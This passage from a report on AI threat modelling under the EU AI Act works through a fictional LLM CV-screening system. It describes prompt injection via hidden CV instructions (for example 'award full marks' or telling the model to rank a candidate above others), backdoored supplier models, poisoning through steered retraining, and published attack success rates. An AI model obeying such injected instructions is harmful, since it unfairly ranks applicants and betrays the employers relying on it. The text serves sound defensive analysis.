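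The best evidence for catalogues comes from air-traffic management. In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues (2015) note that risk assessment methods come with catalogues to make up for a lack of security expertise. They compared professionals without this expertise, who used either general or field-specific catalogues, with security experts who used none. They report that the non-experts identified threats and controls of the same quality as the experts did, although participants found the method easier to use without catalogues.

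Neither the task nor the catalogues concerned AI, but the result is plausible for AI teams too. The air-traffic professionals knew their field, and the catalogues supplied the security knowledge they lacked. Similarly, the charity's staff know which tenants are at risk and could learn from a catalogue that text in a repair request can act as an instruction. The experiment doesn't show that a catalogue can replace knowledge of the application, because the participants already had that knowledge.

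Labunets, Massacci and colleagues later observed that there was still no evidence-based theory of how effective such catalogues are. They set out to develop one from interviews with 20 experts and experiments with 15 experts and 18 novices.

None of these experiments directly compares starting from the system with starting from a catalogue. A suitable experiment would give two groups the same AI application and have one start from the system and the other from a catalogue. Each group's threats would be checked against a reference list drawn up by people who know the application's users, so that the list included threats missing from every catalogue. Until someone does this, the case for starting from the system rests mainly on the argument that catalogues lack facts about the application, and on examples such as the solar company's labels.

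### Cost, skill and disagreement between teams

Threat modelling takes a lot of time. The student teams spent 25 hours on average, about half of it writing up what they had found. Not counting the writing, they found 1.8 correct threats an hour. With the more elaborate system in the third year, the average rose to almost 74 hours and the rate fell to 0.5 an hour. Scandariato and colleagues calculate that checking every element of the diagrams exhaustively would take one analyst between 7 and 26 working days. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) cites earlier research that such analysis requires much manual effort and security experts. It adds that companies are nevertheless doing more architectural threat and risk analysis, which had increased by more than 65 per cent in an industry study of 128 organisations.

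Teams can reduce the work by treating similar elements as one. If an attacker could eavesdrop on any of five similar connections, the team writes the threat down once, as the students did. A small team can also limit the first session to the functions that could do most harm. Knowing which threats don't matter makes up for some of the effort, because the team can avoid paying for defences against them. For the charity, an afternoon with the staff who deal with endangered tenants would probably have been enough to find its worst problem. The study found no link between the time a team spent and the number of correct threats it found.

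The objection that results depend on who does the analysis is harder to answer. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* describes the company's version of STRIDE as usable by non-experts. On average, the students rated the first two steps easy and the rest no harder than normal, but they didn't realise how much they had missed. The teams that rated finding threats as more difficult also tended to find more of them. Scandariato and colleagues suggest that awareness of the difficulty may lead to better results, but finding many threats could also make the job harder. Either way, a team shouldn't take an easy session as a sign that it has finished.

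Different teams also get different results from the same material. Students in the first two years chose which part of the newspaper system to analyse, so teams that worked on the same part can be compared.

| Part of the system | Correct threats found by each team |
|---|---|
| Consumers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 |
| Journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 |
| Whole system | 13, 15, 22 |

The team that found 53 correct threats had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but also reported the most incorrect threats, 15. The three teams that analysed the whole system found about 17 correct threats on average, compared with 23 for the seven that analysed a part. This only weakly supports Shostack's preference for a narrow scope, because the difference depends on the two teams that found 38 and 53.

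Two teams using the same checklist would probably agree more, but both would leave out whatever the checklist omits. Disagreement between two threat models is useful if the teams compare them, because each team can learn about threats that only the other found.

Combining the work of several teams should therefore help. If each team finds 36 per cent of the threats and their omissions are independent, two teams together find

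1 − 0.64² ≈ 0.59,

or 59 per cent, and three find about 74 per cent. Real omissions are unlikely to be fully independent, since teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other kind. But Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that teams repeatedly forgot in the two categories with the most omissions, and found none. Two people who work separately for an hour before they compare notes may get much of the benefit at little extra cost, especially if one knows the model and the other knows the users.

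Language models may reduce the work further. OWASP AI Exchange offers a Threat Advisor, an AI tool that asks users about their system and identifies which threats apply. It draws on the Exchange's own material, so it may well be limited to AI-specific assets too. A team can test this by describing a system whose worst threat the team already knows. If the charity described its chatbot and the tool never asked who might impersonate a tenant, the charity would know to use the tool for step 6 and do step 5 itself.

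## A worked example: a system that screens job applications

Suppose a software company sells employers a system that reads job applications and picks out the people a recruiter should consider. Under the AI Act, the company is the provider and each employer that uses the system is a deployer. The system is high-risk because Annex III of the Act covers systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They studied a recruitment system with an Italian bank. The example system has similar stages, plus a store of past hires and regular retraining. It is fictional, as are all numbers without a named source.

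### How the system works and who controls its data

1. An applicant types her name, date of birth and contact details into a web form and uploads her CV as a PDF. She doesn't need an account.
2. A duplicate check looks for an earlier application for the same job with the same name and date of birth. If it finds one, the new application replaces it.
3. A program extracts the text of the CV. A language model, which the provider got from a supplier and fine-tuned, turns the text into a list of facts.
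4. A search finds the five past hires with the most similar careers, along with the employer's ratings of their work. The model compares the applicant with them and gives her a score from 0 to 100.
5. Within minutes, the website tells her whether she is a weak, possible or strong match.
6. After the deadline, a recruiter sees the 20 applicants with the highest scores and decides whom to invite for interview. A typical job attracts 1,000 applications.
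7. Every six months, the provider retrains the model on the latest 5,000 decisions by recruiters.

The system must never reject an applicant because of what someone else did or for a reason unrelated to the job. The assets therefore include fair treatment of applicants, as well as personal data, the training records and the employer's money.

| Data flow | Who controls the content | Trust boundary it crosses |
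|---|---|---|
| Form and CV to the website | Anyone with an internet connection | Public to provider |
| CV text to the model | Still the applicant | Outside text to the provider's instructions, within one input |
| Records of past hires to the model | The employer, and the past hires who wrote their own CVs | Employer to provider |
| Match level to the applicant | The provider | Provider to public |
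| Shortlist to the recruiter | All applicants together, because each one's rank depends on the others | Provider to employer |
| Decisions to the training data | Each recruiter | Employer to provider |
| Original model to the provider | The supplier | Supplier to provider |

The boundary inside the model's input is the weakest. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes the problem formally. Let *I* be the part of the input that contains the operator's instructions. An injection is possible if some piece of text *t* from the CV ends up in that part:

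t ⊆ I.

Barach's defence puts the CV between markers and tells the model never to follow instructions found between them. In a test on 104 synthetic documents, this alone stopped every attack, while filters without the markers let 16.7 per cent through. But Barach used a simulated model that obeys only instructions outside the markers, so the markers were bound to work. With a real language model, the provider should assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions inside them.

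### Working through the two lists

All five items in Article 15(5) have some meaning for this system.

- **Data poisoning:** somebody alters the recruiters' decisions before the provider retrains the model on them.
- **Model poisoning:** the supplier's model has a backdoor that gives a high score to any CV containing a certain phrase. The provider would have to ask the supplier about this, and Punzi and colleagues warn that providers may struggle to get such technical information.
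- **Adversarial examples:** an applicant words or formats a CV so that the model overestimates her.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** somebody recovers past hires' details from the model's answers.
- **Model flaws:** the model rewards something irrelevant, such as a hobby that many past hires shared, and applicants take advantage of it.

The ten entries of OWASP's 2026 LLM list add some detail.

| Entry | What it means here |
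|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | A CV contains an instruction to award full marks |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | The model's comparison reveals a past hire's poor rating to a recruiter who shouldn't see it |
| 3. Excessive Agency | The model has no tools, but nobody reads the 980 applications below the shortlist |
| 4. Supply Chain | An attacker tampers with the supplier's model or with the program that reads PDFs |
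| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | As in Article 15(5), plus false records in the store of past hires |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption | Somebody uploads thousands of 300-page CVs |
| 7. Misinformation | The model invents a qualification or overlooks a real one |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | Applicants find out the scoring instructions |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | An applicant imitates the career of a highly rated past hire, so that the search returns a flattering comparison |
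| 10. Improper Output Handling | Code in a CV passes through the model and runs in the recruiter's browser |

Excessive Agency applies to this system, though a hurried team might rule it out because the model can't send or delete anything. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, the entry also covers excessive autonomy, such as an irreversible action without human approval. The model's scores effectively reject 980 people, and no human approves the rejections.

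This pass is quick and worth doing because a team focused on unfair scores can easily forget other risks, such as the code that runs in a recruiter's browser. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes an applicant who splits a malicious prompt across a CV, and its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* describes a CV with instructions in white text on a white background. A team that read these examples would expect applicants to hide instructions.

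### What applicants really hide

Most applicants who hide text in their CVs hide data, such as extra skills or invented experience, rather than instructions. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. Its detector looks for text that is tiny or nearly the same colour as the background, then has a language model judge whether the applicant hid it deliberately. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 per cent. Over 90 per cent of the flagged CVs contained hidden data but no hidden instructions. Some dated from 2019, so applicants were probably trying to fool keyword searches before employers used language models.

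Zhang and colleagues call the 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, but it could be wrong in either direction. They estimate that 86 per cent of the flags are correct, which would reduce the figure to about 0.9 per cent. On the other hand, they checked only 100 of the 61,151 CVs that two detectors had both passed as clean. They found no hidden text in these 100, but if 3 per cent of the 61,151 contained some, the chance of such a result would still be

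0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The true share could therefore be a few times higher than 1 per cent. In the data set that goes back furthest, the measured share was 0.6 to 0.8 per cent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025.

The difference between hidden instructions and hidden skills affects which defence a team should buy. Zhang and colleagues ran three general prompt injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor seven. DataSentinel found 87, but fewer than one in a hundred of its warnings were correct. The researchers had chosen the 100 from CVs that their own detectors flagged, so the test isn't a fair comparison between those detectors and the general ones. It does show that a detector built to recognise instructions can miss most of what applicants hide. A provider that bought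 one because prompt injection is at the top of OWASP's list could therefore still be exposed to most hidden text.

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) also presents real CVs that lead models to overestimate qualifications. Akdemir and Levy work for the job site Indeed, so at least two recruitment businesses have seen manipulated CVs in practice.

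### Applicants and their rivals

The team sets the lists aside and asks what each person connected with the system wants. An applicant wants an interview. Besides hiding text, she can apply several times under invented names and watch how the match level changes. Suppose the level rises from "possible" to "strong" at a certain number of years of experience, somewhere from 1 to 16. If she halves the range with each application, she needs four to find the number, since 2⁴ = 16. She can then exaggerate her real CV just enough to be rated "strong".

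Each test application looks like an ordinary CV, so a filter for hidden text or instructions won't catch it. The system is vulnerable because it quickly tells applicants how well they match the job, a feature that honest applicants appreciate.

A rival applicant would like fewer competitors. He can't change their scores, but he can take up places on the shortlist. Suppose he sends 15 applications from people who don't exist, and all 15 score above every real candidate. The number of real candidates left on the shortlist is

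20 − 15 = 5.

The fake applications make up 15 of 1,015, or 1.5 per cent, but fill 75 per cent of the shortlist. The real candidates who would have come 6th to 20th lose their places. The model has scored every CV correctly, because the fakes describe excellent candidates.

The attack helps the rival only if he is among the best five. In that case, if the recruiter is equally likely to hire any real person on the list, the rival's chance of getting the job rises from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5. If he would have come twelfth, he pushes himself off the list too. Attackers who don't need a place on the shortlist may have a stronger motive. Examples are an internal candidate whom the manager will interview anyway and an agency that wants the employer to give up on direct applications.

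The fakes work because candidates are ranked against each other, and cheating inside a real CV hurts other candidates for the same reason. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten synthetic CVs. In one experiment, all ten candidates had equal experience, and the researchers added a sentence to one CV telling the model to treat that candidate as superior to all the others. This moved the candidate up an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. A sentence that only called the candidate exceptionally well qualified moved the candidate up 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, but 0.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

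In another pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates who cheat can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. Their figures suggest that "occasionally" is too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the direct instruction, where a weaker candidate who cheated gained 6.5 places on average. If the model would otherwise have ranked the weaker five in places 6 to 10, that gain would have moved their average place from 8 to 1.5.

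The benefit to each cheat fell to nearly zero once about 80 per cent of the candidates cheated. That doesn't make widespread cheating harmless. One candidate can move up only if others move down, so all gains and losses add up to zero. If eight candidates out of ten cheat and each gains a mere 0.2 places, the two honest ones lose

8 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.8

places each. The study didn't measure the effects on honest candidates or on shortlists, and it covered only one job description.

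The rival can also target one person. He finds her name and date of birth online, and on the last day for applications he submits a poor CV in her name. The duplicate check replaces her real application with the false one. She receives a rejection and has no reason to suspect anything. If the employer automatically excludes people whose CVs contain hidden text, he can use that defence against her by adding hidden text to the false CV.

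HackerDNA mentions duplicate checks under Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, but that entry is about software that compares embeddings. The check here compares names and dates, so securing the embeddings would not fix this problem.

### A recruiter who steers the retraining

Suppose a recruiter dislikes career breaks and wants the system to dislike them too. She doesn't need to tamper with any records, because the provider will turn her ordinary decisions into training data. Of the 5,000 records, 200 concern people who took a career break, and recruiters would normally invite 40 per cent of them, or 80 people. She handles 125 of the 200, of whom she would normally invite 50, and she rejects them all. The share invited falls to

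(80 − 50) / 200 = 15 per cent.

She has steered only 50 of 5,000 decisions, or 1 per cent. If recruiters normally invite 40 per cent of applicants, the overall rate drops to 39 per cent, which nobody would notice. How far the model's scores would fall depends on how the provider trains it, so it can't be calculated from these figures. But the model would learn from the records that a career break strongly predicts rejection.

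The damage could also sustain itself. Once people with career breaks get lower scores, fewer of them reach the shortlist, so other recruiters make fewer decisions that could correct the model. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's page, covers such feedback loops. It requires developers of systems that keep learning after they go on the market to remove the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.

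Both lists include data poisoning, and OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers the manipulation of fine-tuning data to introduce bias. An engineer who reads these entries will probably protect the database of decisions against changes. That wouldn't help, because every record accurately states what the recruiter decided. She also has permission to make the decisions, so she may not be an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15(5). A prejudiced recruiter who has never heard of retraining would produce the same records, so the provider needs a control that works without knowing the recruiter's intention.

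### Employers and CV-writing services

An employer may want to avoid hiring older people without writing down an unlawful rule. It can leave everyone who was over 50 when hired out of the store of past hires. The model may then score older applicants lower because it compares them with people whose careers look quite different, and the employer can blame the software if someone complains.

Barach leaves unfair scoring by the operator out of the threat model for *ResumeShield*, arguing that other tools address it. That is reasonable for a tool that detects injections, but it would be a poor choice for the provider here, which sells the system to employers and decides how much control they have over the store.

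A CV-writing service wants its customers to get interviews, so it could hide a list of skills in its template without telling them. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports that tutorials, templates and online videos are spreading the trick of hiding text in CVs. An applicant whose CV contains hidden text may therefore be a cheat, an unaware customer of such a service or the victim of a false duplicate.

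The service can also learn the scoring rule without sending any fake applications. If 300 of its customers share their match levels, it has 300 results to compare. Limits on repeated applications wouldn't prevent this, because each customer applies once.

### Ranking six threats

The team rates likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and multiplies it by impact:

- 1: no direct harm, but another attack becomes easier
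- 2: harm that would be easy to put right
- 3: one or a few applicants wrongly lose their chance
- 4: most of a shortlist is worthless
- 5: applicants for many jobs suffer

The last column shows the result if the likelihood of a false duplicate is 3 instead of 2.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Product | Product after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides text in a CV | 5 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
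| A recruiter steers the retraining | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Fake applications fill the shortlist | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| A rival files a false duplicate | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| An employer selects past hires to exclude a group | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| An applicant learns the rule from test applications | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

After the change, the false duplicate replaces the fake applications in third place. If the provider had money for only three measures, a one-point difference on a five-point scale would decide which threat it ignored. Only the highest likelihood score is based on published data. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about ten such CVs per job. The other five scores are guesses, and a team could reasonably make different ones. The provider should at least check whether a threat just below the cut-off has a cheap remedy. The false duplicate has one, because the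 system could keep both applications when a second arrives and write to the contact address on the first.

### Measures for the top three

To guard against hidden text in CVs, the provider can turn each page into an image and give the model only the text that software reads from the image. This removes most white or microscopic text, whether it contains instructions or skills. The software may still read faint text that people overlook, and it may misread unusual layouts, so the provider should test it on honest CVs too.

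Removing the text is better than rejecting the applicant, because detectors raise false alarms. In the sample where Zhang and colleagues compared their detectors, the faster one flagged 793 of 62,029 CVs. At that rate, it would flag about 13 of 1,000 applications, and about two of those would be false alarms. Other defences have larger side effects. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden instructions, invisible keywords, fabricated experience and manipulated job requirements on models that screen CVs. Some types of attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Warning the model in its prompt reduced attacks by 10.1 per cent but increased false rejections by 12.5 per cent. Special training did a little better, reducing attacks by 15.4 per cent and increasing false rejections by 10.4 per cent. Fair treatment is one of the assets, so a defence that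 rejects more honest applicants causes some of the same harm as an attack.

The provider should also limit the length of CVs. Zhang and colleagues' slower detector, which compared page images with the extracted text, failed mainly on unusually long CVs, such as those over 20 pages, because it ran out of time. An attacker could pad a CV to get past such a check.

Applicants could still flatter or lie in visible text. Barach observes that an attacker who leaves an instruction visible gives up the secrecy that made the attack attractive. In this system, a successful attack also puts the CV on the shortlist, where it is read by a recruiter who would notice an instruction to award full marks but probably not an invented year of experience.

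**Steered retraining.** Before each retraining, the provider can compare how often each recruiter invites applicants from particular groups. The recruiter in this example invited none of 125 people with career breaks, while her colleagues invited 30 of 75. The provider can then leave out her records until someone at the employer has reviewed them. The comparison catches prejudice as well as deliberate steering, but only for characteristics that somebody thought to compare. If she had turned down applicants from one college instead, the provider might have missed it.

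**Fake applications.** The employer can require the 20 people on the shortlist to confirm their identity in a short video call, and replace anyone who doesn't with the next person on the list. If the 15 fakes drop out, the 15 real candidates they displaced return to the shortlist. Checking 20 people takes much less work than checking 1,000, and honest applicants lower down the list don't have to prove who they are. The provider should also keep the fakes out of the training data. Otherwise, the model would learn from 15 cases in which an excellent CV led to no interview.

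To test this measure, the provider could submit 15 fake applications to a trial vacancy and see whether the shortlist fills up again. The team should review the threat model if the provider retrains the model more often, lets it send rejections itself or gives applicants more detail about their scores.

### What the two lists named

In the table, "named" means an engineer could recognise the threat from the entry and act on it. "Broad class" means the entry covers the threat but doesn't specifically identify it.

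| Threat | Five items of Article 15(5) | OWASP LLM list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a CV | Broad class: adversarial examples | Named: Prompt Injection |
| Hidden skills in a CV | Named: adversarial examples | Broad class: Prompt Injection |
| Fake applications that fill the shortlist | Absent | Absent |
| A false duplicate in a rival's name | Absent | Absent |
| A recruiter who steers retraining through ordinary decisions | Broad class: data poisoning | Broad class: Data and Model Poisoning |
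| Test applications that reveal the scoring rule | Broad class: confidentiality attacks | Broad class: Hidden Context Exposure |
| An employer that selects past hires to exclude a group | Absent | Broad class: Data and Model Poisoning |
| A CV-writing service that hides text without the customer's knowledge | Broad class: adversarial examples | Broad class: Prompt Injection |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The general duty in the first sentence of Article 15(5) still applies, so the provider can't ignore the fakes and the false duplicate just because the five items omit them. Other catalogues would have helped too. The test applications are close to NIST's class for model extraction, "model skewing" on OWASP's older machine learning list describes the steered retraining quite well, and asking STRIDE's question about spoofing leads almost directly to the false duplicate.

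This invented example shows that a system can face threats that both lists omit, and it shows which facts about the system reveal them. It can't show how common such threats are, because the system's weaknesses were also invented: a duplicate check that relies on names, a fixed number of places, and a website that shows match levels within minutes. With a different design, the table could have had no "absent" entries. The example also doesn't prove that going through the actors finds more threats than going through the lists, because the same author did both and knew what to look for.

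## When a threat model is good enough: "appropriate" security and the draft European standard

The provider of the recruitment system could add threats to its table for years without finding them all, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but the Act doesn't require completeness. The article doesn't mention threat models, but a provider could hardly show that its solutions suit the risks without something like one.

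### What "appropriate" means in the Act

Two other articles help define "appropriate". Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider therefore can't leave out a defence that competent teams routinely use, such as restricting what a model can do after it has read text from untrusted sources, but it doesn't have to adopt a technique that has worked only in a single research paper. Many defences against prompt injection fall between these two, and the provider has to justify its choice to use them or leave them out.

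Article 9 requires the provider to repeat a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them and adopt measures against them. This gives threat catalogues an indirect legal role. A provider could hardly claim that prompt injection was unforeseeable when OWASP ranks it first. It also couldn't safely call a threat unforeseeable because it is missing from the catalogues, since the provider knows things about its own system that their publishers don't.

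Some risk will remain after all this, and Article 9 requires that the provider can judge it acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a team accepts ten threats, each with a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or 18 per cent. A team that signs off each threat separately may never notice that it has accepted this.

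The Act sets no figure for "acceptable" risk. The provider first decides what is acceptable, and for most uses listed in Annex III, including exams and recruitment, it also assesses its own conformity without an outside inspector. An authority may disagree later, quite possibly after an incident.

There are good legal and technical reasons not to read "appropriate" as requiring complete protection. A rule about acceptable residual risk would be pointless if no risk could remain. Nobody can test every sentence that a language model might receive, and attackers change their methods once they know the defences. Mu and colleagues also found that stronger defences can reject more honest applicants, and Article 15 requires accuracy as well as security.

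### The procedure in prEN 18282

A standard could make all this more definite. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting one, *prEN 18282* (2026), specifically for Article 15(5). Its contents list, introduction and many of its definitions are free to read, but the requirements, in clauses 5 to 12, are in the full text, which the German standards body DIN (2026) sells from 149.80 euros. The free pages therefore show the procedure but not how strict it is.

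The order of the clauses resembles that of an application-specific threat model:

1. Determine the circumstances: the system's context, its assets and how people will operate it.
2. Identify vulnerabilities that are specific to AI.
3. Identify the relevant threats and link them to the vulnerabilities.
4. Determine which risks are relevant and which are acceptable.
5. Select measures for each of the five items in Article 15(5).
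6. Test the measures against acceptance criteria.
7. Document the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests.

A provider that starts threat modelling with a published list of attacks would be working in the wrong order. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard gives examples of threats only in an "informative", or non-binding, annex. The annex on AI-specific assets is "normative", so it is part of the requirements.

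For each of the five legal items, the draft has separate subclauses on measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" here means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time, which is narrower than its usual meaning. The table applies the five verbs to the essay-marking system, assuming somebody has slipped essays with false marks into its training data. The measures are illustrations and don't come from the draft.

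| Verb | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept training essays only from named examiners |
| Detect | Have a second examiner re-mark a random sample |
| Respond | Stop the retraining and set the suspect essays aside |
| Resolve | Remove the false marks and retrain from the last clean data |
| Control | Keep the previous model ready, and require a human to check marks near the pass line |

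A team that fills in such a table for its own system will quickly notice if all its measures fall under "prevent", which is common and risky.

Generative AI has its own clause, 10.6. Judging by the page numbers in the contents list from DIN (2026), it takes up about a page or less, compared with roughly eleven for the five legal items, and it isn't divided by the five verbs. That seems short for the clause most likely to deal with prompt injection, although other clauses may cover parts of the problem.

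### How the definitions stretch the Act

CEN-CENELEC defines several of the Act's terms more widely than the Act explains them. That settles some cases that fit Article 15(5) badly.

| Case | Where it belongs under the draft's definitions |
|---|---|
| Someone plants a false document in a collection that the finished system searches | Data poisoning, which includes poisoning data used in retrieval |
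| An intruder alters the weights after training | Model poisoning, which includes manipulating a model's parameters |
| A student extracts the hidden marking instructions | Confidentiality attack, which includes extracting system prompts |
| An essay contains an instruction that triggers an unwanted action | Indirect prompt injection, which the draft defines separately |
| Someone copies essays from an ordinary database | Conventional cybersecurity, which the draft excludes |

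The wider definitions make sense for engineers, who would want to protect the searched documents whatever the attack is called. They are less certain legally, because a standard can't amend the Act and a court could still decide that "data poisoning" in Article 15(5) means only manipulating training data. The draft is also inconsistent, because its scope clause repeats the Act's narrower wording.

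The definition of "adversarial example", however, is narrower than the Act's wording. It requires "a small perturbation" of a typical input, whereas the Act covers any input designed to make the model err. An applicant who hides two pages of invented skills in a CV has made a large change, which falls outside the definition. The attack probably still counts as model evasion, which CEN-CENELEC defines as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, but a provider that looked up only "adversarial example" might miss it.

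The draft standard's definition of a model flaw is its most useful, because the Act doesn't define the term. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. A note adds that such flaws can come from insufficient constraints on the model's behaviour, which would plausibly cover a marking model that rewards students for repeating themselves. But another note describes flaws as existing independently of attacks. That note should prevail over the wording of the definition, because if a weakness counted only once somebody exploited it, a provider wouldn't have to look for it beforehand, which would defeat the purpose of a security standard.

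A note to the definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats that "cause harm to an organization". Read alone, the note would leave out the applicant who loses a job because a rival replaced her application. But the introduction and Article 9 both mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so providers should count harm to people outside the organisation.

### Concessions and "objective criteria"

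The introduction contains four principles for interpreting the draft, and two set out substantial limits. One is that techniques for securing AI "cannot be equally mature or available" for every type of system, so a provider may use an alternative where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, but must justify it in its technical documentation. The other is that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so following the standard doesn't guarantee protection against all attacks.

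The first concession is necessary because a fixed list of techniques would soon be out of date, and some techniques would be impossible for certain models. But it also creates a loophole, since a provider could describe any expensive technique as not reasonably attainable. The condition's value depends on whether anyone competent reads the justification.

These concessions are hard to reconcile with the scope clause, under which the standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal. Before the draft existed, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had already argued that neither the Act nor its technical standards were likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions in the Act's essential requirements.

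Both may be right, because they concern different decisions. Suppose a provider sets itself the goal that no more than 1 per cent of prompt injections succeed. Whether it has reached that goal is an objective matter that testers can investigate. Whether 1 per cent is low enough is another matter. If 500 essays contain a hidden instruction, about five students get a false mark, and the college can correct these when it finds them. If the system is an agent that can permanently delete exam records, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

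1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The same success rate could be tolerable in one system and disastrous in the other. According to the contents list, acceptance criteria take up less than a page, which is too little to set thresholds for every kind of high-risk system, so CEN-CENELEC probably leaves providers to set and justify their own. If so, the standard will make a provider's work easier to check, but providers will still have to make the hardest judgement themselves.

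### When following the standard will have legal effect

A draft standard has no legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each AI standard after CEN and CENELEC publish it. If the standard accurately reflects the Act, the Commission has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a system built to it meets the Act's requirements unless they can show otherwise. Providers may comply in another way, but they must then show for themselves that their system meets the requirements.

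The presumption applies only to what the standard covers, and prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific security. It does not cover an attacker who steals an engineer's password and lowers the pass mark. It probably also excludes the two threats to the recruitment system that both lists missed, since a duplicate check and a fixed shortlist would be just as easy to abuse if the scores came from hand-written rules. The first sentence of Article 15(5) covers all these attacks, so a provider could follow the standard perfectly and still breach the Act.

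The draft is still some way from being cited. National bodies collected comments on it in an enquiry from mid-May to mid-July 2026, and the result doesn't seem to be public. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a project page from the Lithuanian standards body, lists a formal vote as a later stage. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027. That date may slip, because the draft reached the enquiry more than eight months late, despite the exceptional measures to speed up AI standards announced in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

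The only precedent is EN 18286, on quality management. Its enquiry began on 30 October 2025, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October 2026, 349 days after the enquiry began. The enquiry for prEN 18282 began on 7 May 2026. At the same pace, it would be cited in late April 2027, about seven months before Article 15 starts to apply to exam and recruitment systems. This forecast is weak because it rests on one precedent, and a security standard may well attract more objections than a management standard.

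Providers can't count on a further delay if the standard is late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on when standards are published. Official guidance may not make up for a late standard either. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to develop guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, but the guidelines in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, which summarises developments up to the summer of 2026, cover general-purpose models, transparency and the classification of high-risk systems.

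How these standards are developed is also disputed. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a standard in effect determines how much security risk to students or job applicants is acceptable, they have an interest in knowing who decided.

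Under Article 42(2), a system is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The scheme must have been cited in the Official Journal. The presumption again applies only as far as the certificate or statement covers those requirements, so a buyer should ask what the assessors examined.

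### Two neighbouring standards

Two other standards cover similar topics without this legal effect. *prEN 304 223* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general, and ETSI has since released the final version. It could suit the company with the email filter, since the filter isn't a high-risk system. But the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, so a provider shouldn't expect EN 304 223 to bring a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

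In Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, Scott Cadzow, chair of the ETSI committee responsible, claims that organisations "can have full confidence" in resilient AI systems because of the work. That is too strong a claim for a set of baseline requirements, and the fourth principle of prEN 18282 is more realistic.

ISO/IEC 27090 is international guidance on security threats to AI systems. CEN-CENELEC adapted the definitions of data poisoning and model theft in the draft European standard from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so a team that uses both documents should find the vocabulary familiar. A provider can use the ISO/IEC guidance to identify threats and measures, but can't demonstrate compliance with the Act by citing it.

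### Four tests of sufficiency

Until a standard is in force, and for systems outside the Act, a team needs tests it can apply itself. Each of the four tests below can show that a threat model isn't good enough yet, but none proves that it is complete.

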